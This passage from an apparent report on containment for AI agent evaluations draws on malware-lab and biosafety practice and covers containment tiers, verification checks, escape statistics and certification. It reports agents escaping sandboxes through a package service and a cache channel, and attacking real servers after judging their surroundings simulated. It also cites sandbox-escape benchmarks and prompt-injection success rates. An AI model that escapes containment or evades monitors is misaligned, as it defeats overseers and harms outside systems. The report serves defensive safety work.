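Repetition makes this worse, because an evaluator may run the same agent on the same task thousands of times and see it act differently each time. Malware laboratories also run software on a large scale, but the 10,670 samples that Rossow and colleagues ran were all different. Suppose an agent tries an unexpected route in 1 of every 500 runs. An evaluator who bases the policy on 50 trial runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, since (1 − 1/500)^50 is about 0.90. Over the next 5,000 runs, it will happen about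 ten times.

(Malware isn't perfectly repeatable either. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, point out that a sample often depends on outside servers that the laboratory doesn't control. When those servers change, the sample's behaviour can change too.)

An agent's link to its model resembles a botnet machine's link to its operator. A laboratory can't simulate either link because it can't invent the model's replies or the operator's orders. But the developer or evaluator, not a criminal, controls the other end of the agent's link and can record or cut it.

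Evaluators also set the task, so they usually know in advance what it requires and can supply it inside the test. A malware analyst has to discover what a sample uses the internet for, and may need a live connection to find out. The malware laboratories' case for outside access is therefore a poor precedent for most agent tests.

Kreibich and colleagues also think they can run malware safely only until attack traffic and control traffic become so blended that nobody can meaningfully tell them apart. An agent with open internet access in a hacking test is probably past that point, because it may use similar requests to download a tool, study a target and attack it. By the researchers' standard, such a test needs a closed network.

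### Software that behaves differently under analysis

According to Alrawi and colleagues, most malware in the wild uses tactics to evade analysis. It may check for signs of a virtual machine and stop working if it finds them. Analysts respond by hiding some of these signs and adding documents, pictures and browsing history, so that the machine looks more like an ordinary computer that someone has used. GQ can also run samples on physical computers, which take about six minutes each to wipe and reinstall. A physical computer has no signs of virtualisation to detect, but it also lacks the barrier that a virtual machine provides, so containment depends on the network.

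These details can make a large difference. When Alrawi and colleagues ran 1,471 samples, a sandbox set up according to their guidelines recorded between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much activity as one that wasn't. Some samples still failed to run properly in the better sandbox. A run that shows no malicious activity is therefore weak evidence that a program is harmless. The same is true of a low score on a capability evaluation as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

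A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, but the causes and effects are not the same. Malware usually detects a laboratory because its author wrote code to look for one, so an analyst can find that code and work around it. Almost anything, including the wording of the task, can make a model suspect a test, so there may be no single check to find. Malware that detects a laboratory also tends to become inactive, which spoils the analysis but protects other systems. Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents instead carried on attacking real systems because they had concluded that their surroundings were simulated.

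Evaluators can usefully borrow the analysts' method of running the same sample in several environments and comparing its behaviour, which can reveal what the sample reacts to. Anthropic and AISI did something similar when they replayed their incidents with added evidence that the targets were real. An evaluator who makes this comparison should contain the agent equally strictly in every environment, because it may attack in any of them.

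## Do biosafety levels offer a model for tiered requirements?

Malware researchers mostly wrote their own containment policies, but laboratories that handle dangerous microbes share a scale of four biosafety levels. Each level describes a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building design, so a biologist who hears "level 3" knows roughly what kind of laboratory to expect. AI evaluators have no equivalent, which makes the scale an obvious model.

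### What the four levels add

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the US scale in their manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Each level builds on the one below. The table draws mainly on the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association. An aerosol is a cloud of fine airborne droplets or particles, and an autoclave sterilises items with pressurised steam.

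| Level | Typical microbes | Practice | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-studied ones that rarely make healthy adults ill | Training, hand-washing, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves | Little beyond an ordinary laboratory |
| 2 | Ones that cause human disease, with moderate risk | Limited access; an occupational health programme | A safety cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol | Self-closing doors and an eyewash station |
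| 3 | Ones that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access; two layers of container for live material that leaves | A cabinet for all work with infectious material; respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row; air that flows inward |
| 4 | Often fatal ones with no vaccine or treatment, and relatives whose risk of transmission is unknown | A change of clothes on entry and a shower on exit; daily inspections | Air-supplied full-body suits, or fully enclosed cabinets | Airlocks, a sealed shell and separate ventilation |

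The safety cabinet is the primary barrier because it encloses the work. The room is the secondary barrier. Fans remove more air from the room than they supply, so air flows in from the corridor and a leak from the cabinet tends to stay in the room. In an AI evaluation, the sandbox corresponds to the cabinet, and the network around it corresponds to the room.

The choice of level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. The manual recommends level 2 for blood samples that contain HIV but level 3 for growing the virus in large volumes. Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) lists the manual's six steps for assessing risk. Staff identify the hazards of the microbe, then those of the procedure, and choose a level and any extra precautions. They review that choice with biosafety specialists before starting, check that people and equipment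 can do the work safely, and revisit the assessment regularly.

The manual is advisory. Potts, in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes it as a set of performance-based guidelines. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as keeping air from flowing out of the room, and lets the engineer choose how to achieve it.

### How laboratories verify containment

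Many of these results are measurable. According to BMBL's *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards*, the filters in most cabinets must catch at least 99.99% of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, the size that gets through most easily. A technician tests each cabinet when the laboratory installs it, at least once a year after that, and whenever someone moves it, repairs its internal parts or changes a filter. Moving a cabinet can break a filter's seal. The standards organisation NSF has accredited these technicians since 1993, using written and practical exams.

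A biosafety cabinet's certificate does not cover the person using it. In the most common type, the barrier at the front is a curtain of air moving at about one mile an hour, which a sweeping arm movement can break.

The exhaust air from the most enclosed cabinets goes through two filters in a row. If each lets through 1 particle in 10,000, the pair lets through 1 in 100 million. The rates can be multiplied because a particle that gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The same calculation doesn't work for agents, because one that has defeated the first barrier may have found a method that also defeats the next, or may be skilled enough to defeat both.

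Suppose each of two barriers fails in 1 run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in 1 run in a million. But if the agent finds an approach in 1 run in 10,000 that has a 50% chance of defeating each barrier, both fail in at least 1 run in 40,000, which makes an escape about 25 times as likely.

Airflow tests cover breakdowns as well as normal operation. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US work with the microbes and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Its level 3 policy, *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification* (2014), requires someone with ventilation expertise to show that air won't escape the containment area when an exhaust fan breaks, when the power fails, and when the power returns. A brief rise in pressure alone doesn't count as a failure. The tester can hold a smoke stick at the bottom of the closed door to see which way the air is moving.

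A level 3 laboratory repeats these failure tests only after a major change or problem, but it must check alarms, seals, cabinets and inward airflow every year. For level 4, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4)/Animal BSL-4 (ABSL-4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements* (2023) requires the failure tests every 365 days as well.

Evaluators could copy the failure tests almost directly. They would crash the monitor, fill the disk that holds the logs and restart the gateway, checking each time whether the agent gained any access. The annual schedule is less useful. Both biosafety policies treat a change to the logic of the building's control software as a major change that requires a new test. An evaluation platform's software may change every day, so its checks would have to be automatic.

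### Who inspects the laboratories?

The first reviewers are usually colleagues. Many US institutions have a biosafety committee, and institutions that receive NIH money for research with engineered genetic material must have one. Berkeley Lab's committee assesses the containment level, facilities, procedures and training for work with dangerous biological agents, and reviews security and emergency plans.

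The select-agent programme has legal force. Two laws from 2002 direct the health and agriculture departments to regulate listed microbes and toxins, and the resulting rules require containment "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". The programme relies heavily on the manual to decide what is sufficient, so advice that is voluntary for most laboratories is nearly compulsory for those it regulates. Inspectors use the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety*, which has a yes, no or not-applicable box for items such as whether the laboratory has tested every alarm within the past year. Few requirements in the current AI guidance are specific enough to be checked this way.

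The programme covers only what is on its list. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis isn't listed, although laboratories usually grow it at level 3. A private laboratory that receives no federal money may not need a biosafety committee. No single US inspectorate covers every high-containment laboratory, so some institutions set their own standards. The University of California has one that applies to all its high-containment facilities, including leased ones, on top of any federal rules.

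In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, now inspects laboratories that handle dangerous human or animal pathogens. In 2007, the environment and farming department, Defra, still licensed and regulated the foot-and-mouth laboratories at Pirbright in Surrey, and also paid for research there.

### Two failures at approved laboratories

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle and other livestock, broke out on farms near the Pirbright site, which housed a public research institute and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. The outbreak "almost certainly" originated at the site, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*.

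Merial treated its waste water once and then sent it through a drain to the institute's plant for final treatment. HSE concluded that live virus had probably entered the drain from Merial's facilities. VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007) reports HSE's view that waste water then probably leaked out of the pipes and contaminated the soil. Investigators thought that construction vehicles had carried the soil off the site. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) adds that HSE blamed broken pipes, heavy rain and missing biosecurity measures together, and couldn't say with certainty which laboratory was responsible.

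HSE also found that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste. The arrangement allowed virus to survive until the final treatment, so the drain was part of the containment, but it was in too poor a condition to contain the virus. OpenAI's package service was in a similar position in 2026, just outside the barrier that people were watching.

The second failure happened at the CDC itself. In June 2014 staff in a level 3 laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them and checked samples for growth after 24 hours. They saw none, so they sent the material to laboratories with lower containment, where people handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires. The sample plates happened to stay in the incubator for another week before somebody noticed bacteria growing on one. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill.

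The CDC's own report, published that July, blamed mainly the lack of an approved written plan for the work. It also found that the laboratory had used an unapproved sterilisation method and a dangerous strain where a harmless one would have done. Staff had carried the bacteria out themselves after a test that was too short, so the cabinets and the airflow weren't at fault. The current edition of the manual has a new appendix on killing microbes and verifying that they are dead.

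Evaluators also deliberately remove logs, results and programs the agent has written from containment. A researcher who opens an agent's script on an ordinary laptop has moved it to a lower containment level, probably without thinking of it that way. Inspecting the sandbox won't reveal this, just as inspecting the CDC's cabinets wouldn't have revealed a bad sterilisation method.

### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

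The World Health Organization (WHO) also publishes a biosafety manual. Earlier editions sorted microbes into four risk groups and laboratories into four levels. The risk also depends on what people do with the microbe and how well they do it, so a group 3 microbe doesn't always need a level 3 laboratory, though many readers assumed it did.

*Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety*, a proposal published while WHO was revising its biosafety manual, called for less emphasis on risk groups and levels as the starting point, and for controls that are proportionate, affordable and suited to local conditions. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) took this approach. In WHO's example, people do rapid COVID-19 tests outside laboratories, while growing the same virus requires much stronger controls. Cost was part of the argument, since a laboratory that builds more containment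 than its work needs has less money for everything else.

The WHO stopped automatically assigning each microbe to a type of laboratory, but the change was limited. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) shows that the new manual still has one chapter on "heightened control measures" and another on "maximum containment measures". The US manual kept its four levels but also makes risk assessment its core principle.

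Some specialists think that current practice still gives the microbe too much weight in assigning biosafety levels. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) proposes that the exposure a procedure creates should be the main factor. The method still assigns a biosafety level, so one can accept most of the criticism and keep the levels.

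AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A developer might label a model "high-risk" and apply one set of controls to every test of it, whether the test is a quiz or an attack on a simulated network.

### An illustration of tiers for AI evaluations

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on biosafety levels. The levels were still central in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes the standards for each level as sets of technical and operational measures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is instead organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with the levels in an appendix of notes, and version 3.1 has the same appendix. The policy had reached version 3.3 by late May 2026.

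Anthropic's levels governed how the company protected and released a model. The company assigned them partly on the basis of capability tests, which therefore came first, so even when the levels were central, they would not have settled how to run those tests safely.

Tiers for the test infrastructure would depend on at least five things: the model's expected capability, the safeguards removed from it, its tools, its network access and the number of runs. The scheme below is only an illustration. No organisation has adopted it, and the cut-off points are guesses.

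| Tier | When it applies | Minimum containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model only writes text | No sandbox |
| 2 | An agent with weak cyber ability runs code, with its safeguards on | gVisor or something stronger; a connection only to the model; transcript review |
| 3 | The agent has strong cyber ability, or its safeguards are off | A single-use virtual machine; a closed network; a live monitor that can end the run |
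| 4 | The agent may be able to find unknown flaws in the sandbox, and its safeguards are off | Tier 3 plus a second barrier, separate hardware and an engineer on call |

An agent test would move up one tier if the agent can reach any service with an outside connection, or if the evaluator plans more than 1,000 runs. Because the risk accumulates over runs, an evaluator who will accept a 1% chance of an escape over a whole test can tolerate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per run if there are 100 runs, but only about 1 in a million if there are 10,000. (Biologists make a similar allowance for quantity, and the US manual now has an appendix on large-scale work.)

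Three invented evaluations would fall into the tiers like this:

| | Written virology exam | Coding test | Attack on a simulated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected capability | Strong in biology | Weak in cyber | Unknown, probably strong in cyber |
| Safeguards | Off | On | Off |
| Tools | None | Command line | Command line and attack tools |
| Network | None | Packages through a live gateway | Closed |
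| Runs | 500 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Tier | 1 | 3 (2, raised for the gateway) | 4 |

The scheme ignores the subject of the task, so OpenAI's spreadsheet task would also have landed in one of the upper tiers.

A single scale puts the virology exam in the lowest tier even though its transcripts are hazardous, so an evaluator would need a separate scale for who may read and copy them. AISI's separate grades for tooling, host and network partly avoid this problem, but none covers secrecy.

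Tiers would still be useful. A developer could require tier 4 for an unreleased model without negotiating every setting, and a small evaluator would know what to build before asking for access. But evaluators would have a reason to choose the cheaper tier, so someone who isn't waiting for the results should confirm the choice, as a biosafety committee does. The tier should also be a minimum, because a team that has built everything in the tier 3 row may still have a weakness that nobody has checked.

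### Choosing a tier before knowing the hazard

A laboratory that orders anthrax knows how dangerous it is, but an evaluator choosing a security tier for a new model needs information that the test itself is supposed to provide.

Biologists sometimes face a version of this problem, and they usually start at a high biosafety level. Level 4 covers known deadly microbes and related ones whose risk of transmission is unknown. Florida State University's guidance allows work with the related microbes to move to a lower level once there is enough data. UC Davis Health's *Biological Hazards* (2020) tells staff to raise the level if they find signs of a more dangerous microbe than they expected, and to treat all human blood samples as potentially infectious from the start.

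An evaluator can similarly treat a new model as a relative of the last one, with an allowance for progress. Suppose the last model could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. A model released eight months later should complete tasks of about 32 hours. The forecast could easily be off by one doubling, so the evaluator would choose the tier for a model that can complete 64-hour tasks. A small first batch of runs in that tier would show whether the forecast was too low.

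Moving a model to a lower tier is harder, because a failed task is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. A better harness can also make the same model more capable, so a lower tier could stop being safe. Biologists may have years of data from many laboratories before they relax the rules for a microbe, but a developer may replace a model within months. New frontier models would therefore probably be in the top tier most of the time, and the lower tiers would mainly apply to models that several organisations have already tested.

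## How can anyone test that the containment holds?

A test's tier determines what containment evaluators should build, but they still have to check that they built it correctly and that it would stop the model being tested. Anthropic and Irregular believed their machines were offline when they weren't. OpenAI's network blocked direct connections, but its agents still got out. A check that would have caught one of these failures could easily have missed the other, so evaluators need at least four checks.

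| What to check | How | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration matches the design | Compare the settings on the running machines with a written design | The design may be wrong |
| Forbidden connections fail | Try them from inside the sandbox | Routes that nobody thought to try |
| A capable adversary can't get out | Have people and AI models attack the boundary | A better attacker, or the same one with more time |
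| Monitors and shutdown work | Stage harmless violations and time the response | Behaviour unlike the staged kind |

### Checking settings and connections

Comparing settings with a design requires a written design. It should list every permitted connection and each machine's software versions and privileges. When two organisations share a test, both should approve the same list, which would have given Anthropic and Irregular a chance to discover their misunderstanding. The comparison should use the settings in force on the running machines, because a risky default may be active without appearing in the configuration file.

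Anthropic wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Checking this often makes sense because people often find faults when they look for them. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems including broken tasks, opportunities to cheat and misconfigurations. It also required every repaired environment to pass review again before another training run.

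AI models can help with the search. AISI spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its research platform (a copy for trying out changes). Its staff found and fixed several real issues.

A setting may not do what its name suggests, so someone should also test whether forbidden connections are blocked. A short program can do this from a sandbox identical to the agent's, with the same permissions. It tries to contact an outside address, another run's containers and the platform's management systems, and every attempt should fail. The program should also make one connection that is supposed to work, such as the call to the model, to show that the other attempts didn't fail simply because the program was broken.

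Security Arsenal, a security company, recommends repeating the check automatically. A process inside the sandbox regularly tries to reach an outside server and an internal decoy, and a person is paged if any forbidden connection succeeds. The operator controls both destinations, so a leak discovered this way harms nobody.

OpenAI is adding its own automated probers to test regularly whether its controls work. Unlike its tripwires, a prober can find an open route before any agent uses it.

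A refused connection proves only that one request failed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same service by exploiting a different flaw. A test that kept repeating the earlier requests would probably not have detected that flaw.

### Letting the model attack its own sandbox

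An adversary can look for escape routes that aren't on anyone's list. Anthropic recommends using the model that the evaluator is about to test as the adversary, first asking it to examine the configuration for weaknesses without acting on them, and then telling it to try to escape. This order makes sense because the examination carries little risk and lets staff fix the easy faults before the model can use them.

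Testers can limit the damage from a successful escape by supervising closely, withholding internet access and, ideally, placing a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic would like partners to continue this testing "at length" because the evaluation that follows may consist of thousands of runs.

The attacker in this trial is exactly as capable as the agent the sandbox has to hold, which is a considerable advantage over most security tests. However, the model might hold back or fail to report an escape, so evaluators should rely on the outer sandbox's logs, not on the model's account. The trial also runs offline, which removes some of what evaluators need to test. If the real run will have a package source and a gateway, the outer sandbox should contain working copies of both.

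A brief escape test will also understate the risk. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well agents can break out of containers. When asked to escape, advanced models reliably got out of containers with common misconfigurations, though none solved the hardest scenarios. Their success rate rose with the computing budget, so an evaluator who gives a model an hour to escape could miss escapes that it would find during a week-long evaluation.

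Every successful escape in that benchmark used a publicly known flaw, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. Evaluators can therefore no longer reasonably assume that an up-to-date sandbox is safe.

A pre-run trial also becomes outdated as the software around the sandbox changes. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, including their supporting services and configuration. In August it still relied on its existing red teams, the people assigned to attack its defences, for initial assessments while it developed more autonomous, continuous testing.

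A model that is good enough to test a boundary can also do damage if it gets through, so NIST, NSA and CISA rule out AI red teams where a stray action could harm critical systems. For example, if a sandbox shares a cluster with the service that manages access to model weights, an AI attacker that broke out during a test would cause a serious incident.

Evaluators can often avoid this problem by attacking a copy, as AISI did with its staging platform. But the copy needs the same supporting services and links as the original, and those are easy to leave out. When nobody can build a faithful copy, human testers have to do the testing, and they may miss something a model would have found.

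### Testing the monitors and the off switch

A live exercise can reveal failures that an inspection would miss. CISA's red team attacked two US infrastructure organisations at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation took the affected machines offline within 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The red team also read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. Both organisations had a security operations centre, so an inspector who only checked that the centre existed might have passed both.

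An evaluator can run a smaller version of this exercise by having a script make a forbidden but harmless connection during an ordinary run, without telling the on-call staff in advance. The evaluator records when the monitor flags the connection, when somebody answers the page, who decides what to do, and when the run stops.

Repeated exercises measure how often monitoring catches forbidden actions, which is more informative than a statement that monitoring exists. Anthropic estimates that the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they execute. That figure comes from coding work and may not apply to a hacking test, where forbidden actions can look much more like permitted ones.

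Shutdown needs its own test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends testing containment procedures every quarter, including isolation, automatic cut-offs and evidence capture. It also recommends requiring more than one person to authorise a restoration. Quarterly drills seem reasonable for procedures that involve people, but an evaluator should test the automated parts before each high-risk evaluation, because a software update can break them between quarterly tests. The drill should include a case where nobody answers the alert and a search for copies of the agent that are still running.

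### How much does a clean human review prove?

A December 2026 result from AISI should make evaluators less confident in their own reviews. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. The network is part of a series AISI developed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. With their cyber safeguards off and no human help, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

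Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The people who built Zero Energy knew far more about it than the models did, yet the models found a route that the builders hadn't put there. Reviewers who approve an evaluation network are in much the same position, because they can report only that they know of no way out. Their review is still useful because it catches ordinary mistakes, like those that caused Anthropic's incidents, but it is weak evidence about what a stronger attacker might find.

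A clean result from an older model may not be much better. An evaluator who had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail.

The comparison has limits. AISI built the range for models to attack and never certified it as secure. The range had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more starting access than intended. A company network also has many more accounts and services than a sandbox needs, and each may provide a route of attack.

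Some hardened targets still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category, "Elite". Evaluators should keep the containment boundary small and attack it with the strongest model they can get, which may not be the one they are about to evaluate.

### How many clean runs are enough?

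Suppose each run independently has the same chance p of an escape. The chance that n runs all finish without an escape is (1 − p)^n. A clean record would be surprising if this chance were below 5%, so statisticians set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solve for p to find the highest escape rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

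AISI ran its July challenge 122 times, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. By this rule, the escape rate could still be as high as 1 in 40. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an escape.

Real failures can be rarer than that. In its July review, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate.

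| Runs | Highest failure rate still plausible if all are clean | Chance of at least one failure at 1 in 23,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 35% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 99% |

A small evaluator with no recorded incidents and a large developer with several may therefore have equally good containment, since the developer may have had more incidents only because it has run more tests.

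Anthropic's rate is only a rough guide, because four of the six runs involved the same task and the same victim and so were hardly independent. If we count three incidents instead of six runs, the rate is 1 in 47,000, and 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of revealing a failure.

The rate also measures only how often Claude used an open connection to attack someone. A run can count as clean even if the connection was open, so counting clean runs is a very inefficient way to look for a misconfiguration.

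None of the agents in AISI's 122 runs tried to break out, so the clean record is little evidence of how the sandbox would withstand an attack. Supervised escape attempts are much more informative. If 100 of them all fail, the success rate could still be up to 3% per attempt. If agents in ordinary runs try to escape once in 1,000 runs, the escape rate is then at most about 1 in 33,000 runs. Showing this directly would take 100,000 ordinary runs with no escapes.

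This shortcut assumes that an agent acting on its own is no better at escaping than one told to escape. It also requires a decent estimate of how often agents try, which may be hard to get for a new model.

The rule of three also applies to monitors. If a monitor catches 60 staged violations in a row, its miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 5%.

### Do two layers multiply?

If two independent layers each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause then occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Each layer's other failures occur 9 times in 1,000, and they coincide by chance about once in 12,300. The probability that both layers fail is therefore 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 925, which is nearly eleven times as high as for independent layers.

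Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause would defeat all three layers about as often as it defeats two. The failure rate would fall only to about 1 in 1,000. Keeping two layers but reducing the overlap from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about 1 in 5,000.

The shared cause could be an administrator account that can change both layers, an unpatched component they have in common, a connection that both have to allow, or a mistaken belief held by the single team that configured everything. Evaluators can look for an overlap by giving a red team control of one layer and seeing how much easier the other becomes to defeat. This may show that defeating one layer also defeats the other, though it won't give an exact percentage.

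### When the sums mislead

All these calculations treat runs as repeated trials of the same thing, an assumption that fails if agents can pass information to each other. When 30,000 runs share a service that agents can write to, they may behave more like one long attack than 30,000 separate attempts. If that attack fails, the evaluator has one clean result, which strictly rules out only failure rates above 95%.

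Even without communication between runs, a single-attempt success rate can be the wrong figure to report. Anthropic gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt. At least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, so these figures don't show that adapting helped. Quoting only the single-attempt rate would still understate a persistent attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 50.

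A failure rate also applies only to the model tested. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% for Astra. Evaluators could not have predicted this by running Sol more times. Old results are still evidence about configuration mistakes, but evaluators should repeat the escape attempts with each substantially stronger model.

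Changes to the platform cause a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator completes 1,000 runs a day and updates the software every night. At best, the record for any single version can show that its failure rate is below 0.3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would have to leave the software unchanged for a month. Many updates don't affect the boundary, and it would be reasonable to keep adding up runs across those, but someone has to decide which ones they are. OpenAI's package service would have been easy to misjudge, because an update to it may have looked like routine maintenance.

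The arithmetic is therefore more useful for rejecting poorly supported claims than for certifying strong ones. If an evaluator cites 5,000 clean runs as proof of a one-in-a-million escape rate, we can reject the claim without seeing the system, because those runs can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,700.

### What can a mathematical proof add?

Formal verification doesn't rely on counting runs. Engineers specify precisely what a program or configuration must do, and a computer checks a proof that it always does so. Unlike a test, the proof extends beyond the cases somebody tried to every case within its assumptions, including ones no attacker has thought of yet.

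Network rules are a good candidate for formal proof. An engineer could prove that no combination of firewall rules lets traffic from a sandbox reach an outside address, even through several intermediate services. The platform could rerun the proof whenever someone proposes a change and refuse any change that breaks it. Other good candidates are small programs that everything else depends on, such as the code that separates virtual machines or the part of a gateway that reads requests from an agent.

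A proof establishes only what its specification states. A proof in July that OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access would have been correct, but it wouldn't have covered the route through the package service. A better specification would have prohibited indirect access too, but the engineers would have had to recognise that danger first.

The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. A proof that two virtual machines can't exchange messages may leave out the processor's cache, which OpenAI's agents used as a channel in one experiment. The operator may also install a different version of the system from the one the proof covers, or grant an exception for an urgent test. Evaluators still need to check the live settings, try the connections and attack the system, partly to test those assumptions.

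## Who checks and certifies the infrastructure?

As of 5 December 2026, nobody seems to certify evaluation infrastructure against a containment standard, though a small or private scheme may exist. People in the field say that even the basic requirements for certification are missing. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) noted a lack of technical standards for capability evaluations and said few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. In September, Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still relied entirely on tests by developers or vendors they had chosen. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that there are no standards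 for embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside a company.

### From self-assessment to accreditation

Suppose a small company builds a test environment and says that no agent in it can reach the internet. If the company's own engineers check this claim, that is self-assessment. It is cheap and the engineers know the system well, but they may already believe the claim, even if it is wrong.

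In a customer's audit, a developer sends its own staff to inspect the company's security before lending it an unreleased model. The developer can refuse to hand over the model, which gives the company a reason to fix any problems. But the findings usually stay private, so the next customer has to repeat the audit.

An independent assessor has no stake in the result and may publish a report, but it chooses what to examine, so two reports on similar systems can be hard to compare. Certification solves that problem because an independent body checks the environment against a published standard and formally states that it complies. In accreditation, another body, usually a national one, confirms that the certifier or testing laboratory is competent. For example, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits BSI, one of the certification bodies listed alongside CEN's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity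 Assessment* (2024), a European review of methods for checking AI systems.

Any of these checks can be done by reviewing documents or by testing the running system. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a review of a test's methodology can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. An open internet connection is often that kind of error, since the connection may be closed in the design but open in the running system.

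### What existing schemes would cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there, chooses controls and shows auditors that it follows its own rules. A certified evaluator probably has a good inventory of its machines and a plan for handling incidents. But the standard doesn't specify how strong a sandbox must be, and the evaluator can leave its test machines out of scope. It can also accept a risk, as AISI did with open internet access, and still comply if it follows the proper process. A useful question for a certified evaluator is whether its risk assessment treats the agent as a possible attacker.

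ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard for testing laboratories. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records before accrediting it to perform particular tests. This would do a lot to protect the result of an AI evaluation, because a laboratory that had to show its method was valid would have a good chance of noticing an impossible task or a grader that agents can fool. But the standard's requirements for the laboratory's surroundings mainly cover conditions that could affect the measurement. A test that produced accurate scores while its agents attacked a stranger's server might therefore meet most of the requirements.

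Common Criteria certifies security products, such as firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory examines one version of a product, in a stated configuration, against a written list of security claims. A certified firewall would give an evaluator evidence about the firewall, but not about how the evaluator had connected it to other components. Even if every product in OpenAI's old research network had been certified, the package service would still have had its own internet connection. Certifying particular versions also works poorly for software that needs constant security fixes.

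Governments assess whole systems as well as products. In the US, the FedRAMP programme assesses cloud services for use by federal agencies, and a senior official must authorise each agency system and accept its remaining risk. The official's authorisation is the closest existing model for a test environment, because it covers the assembled system and makes one person responsible for the decision. Approval of a cloud service is less useful because it covers only the provider's part of the system. The customer still configures its own machines and network, so an evaluator could leave a connection open even on an approved cloud.

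AEF-1 is the only one of these schemes written for AI evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, and sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities and helped write AEF-1, describes how it meets the standard on model access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. None of its examples covers containing an agent during a test, although one involves requesting models without safety filters, for which containment is more important.

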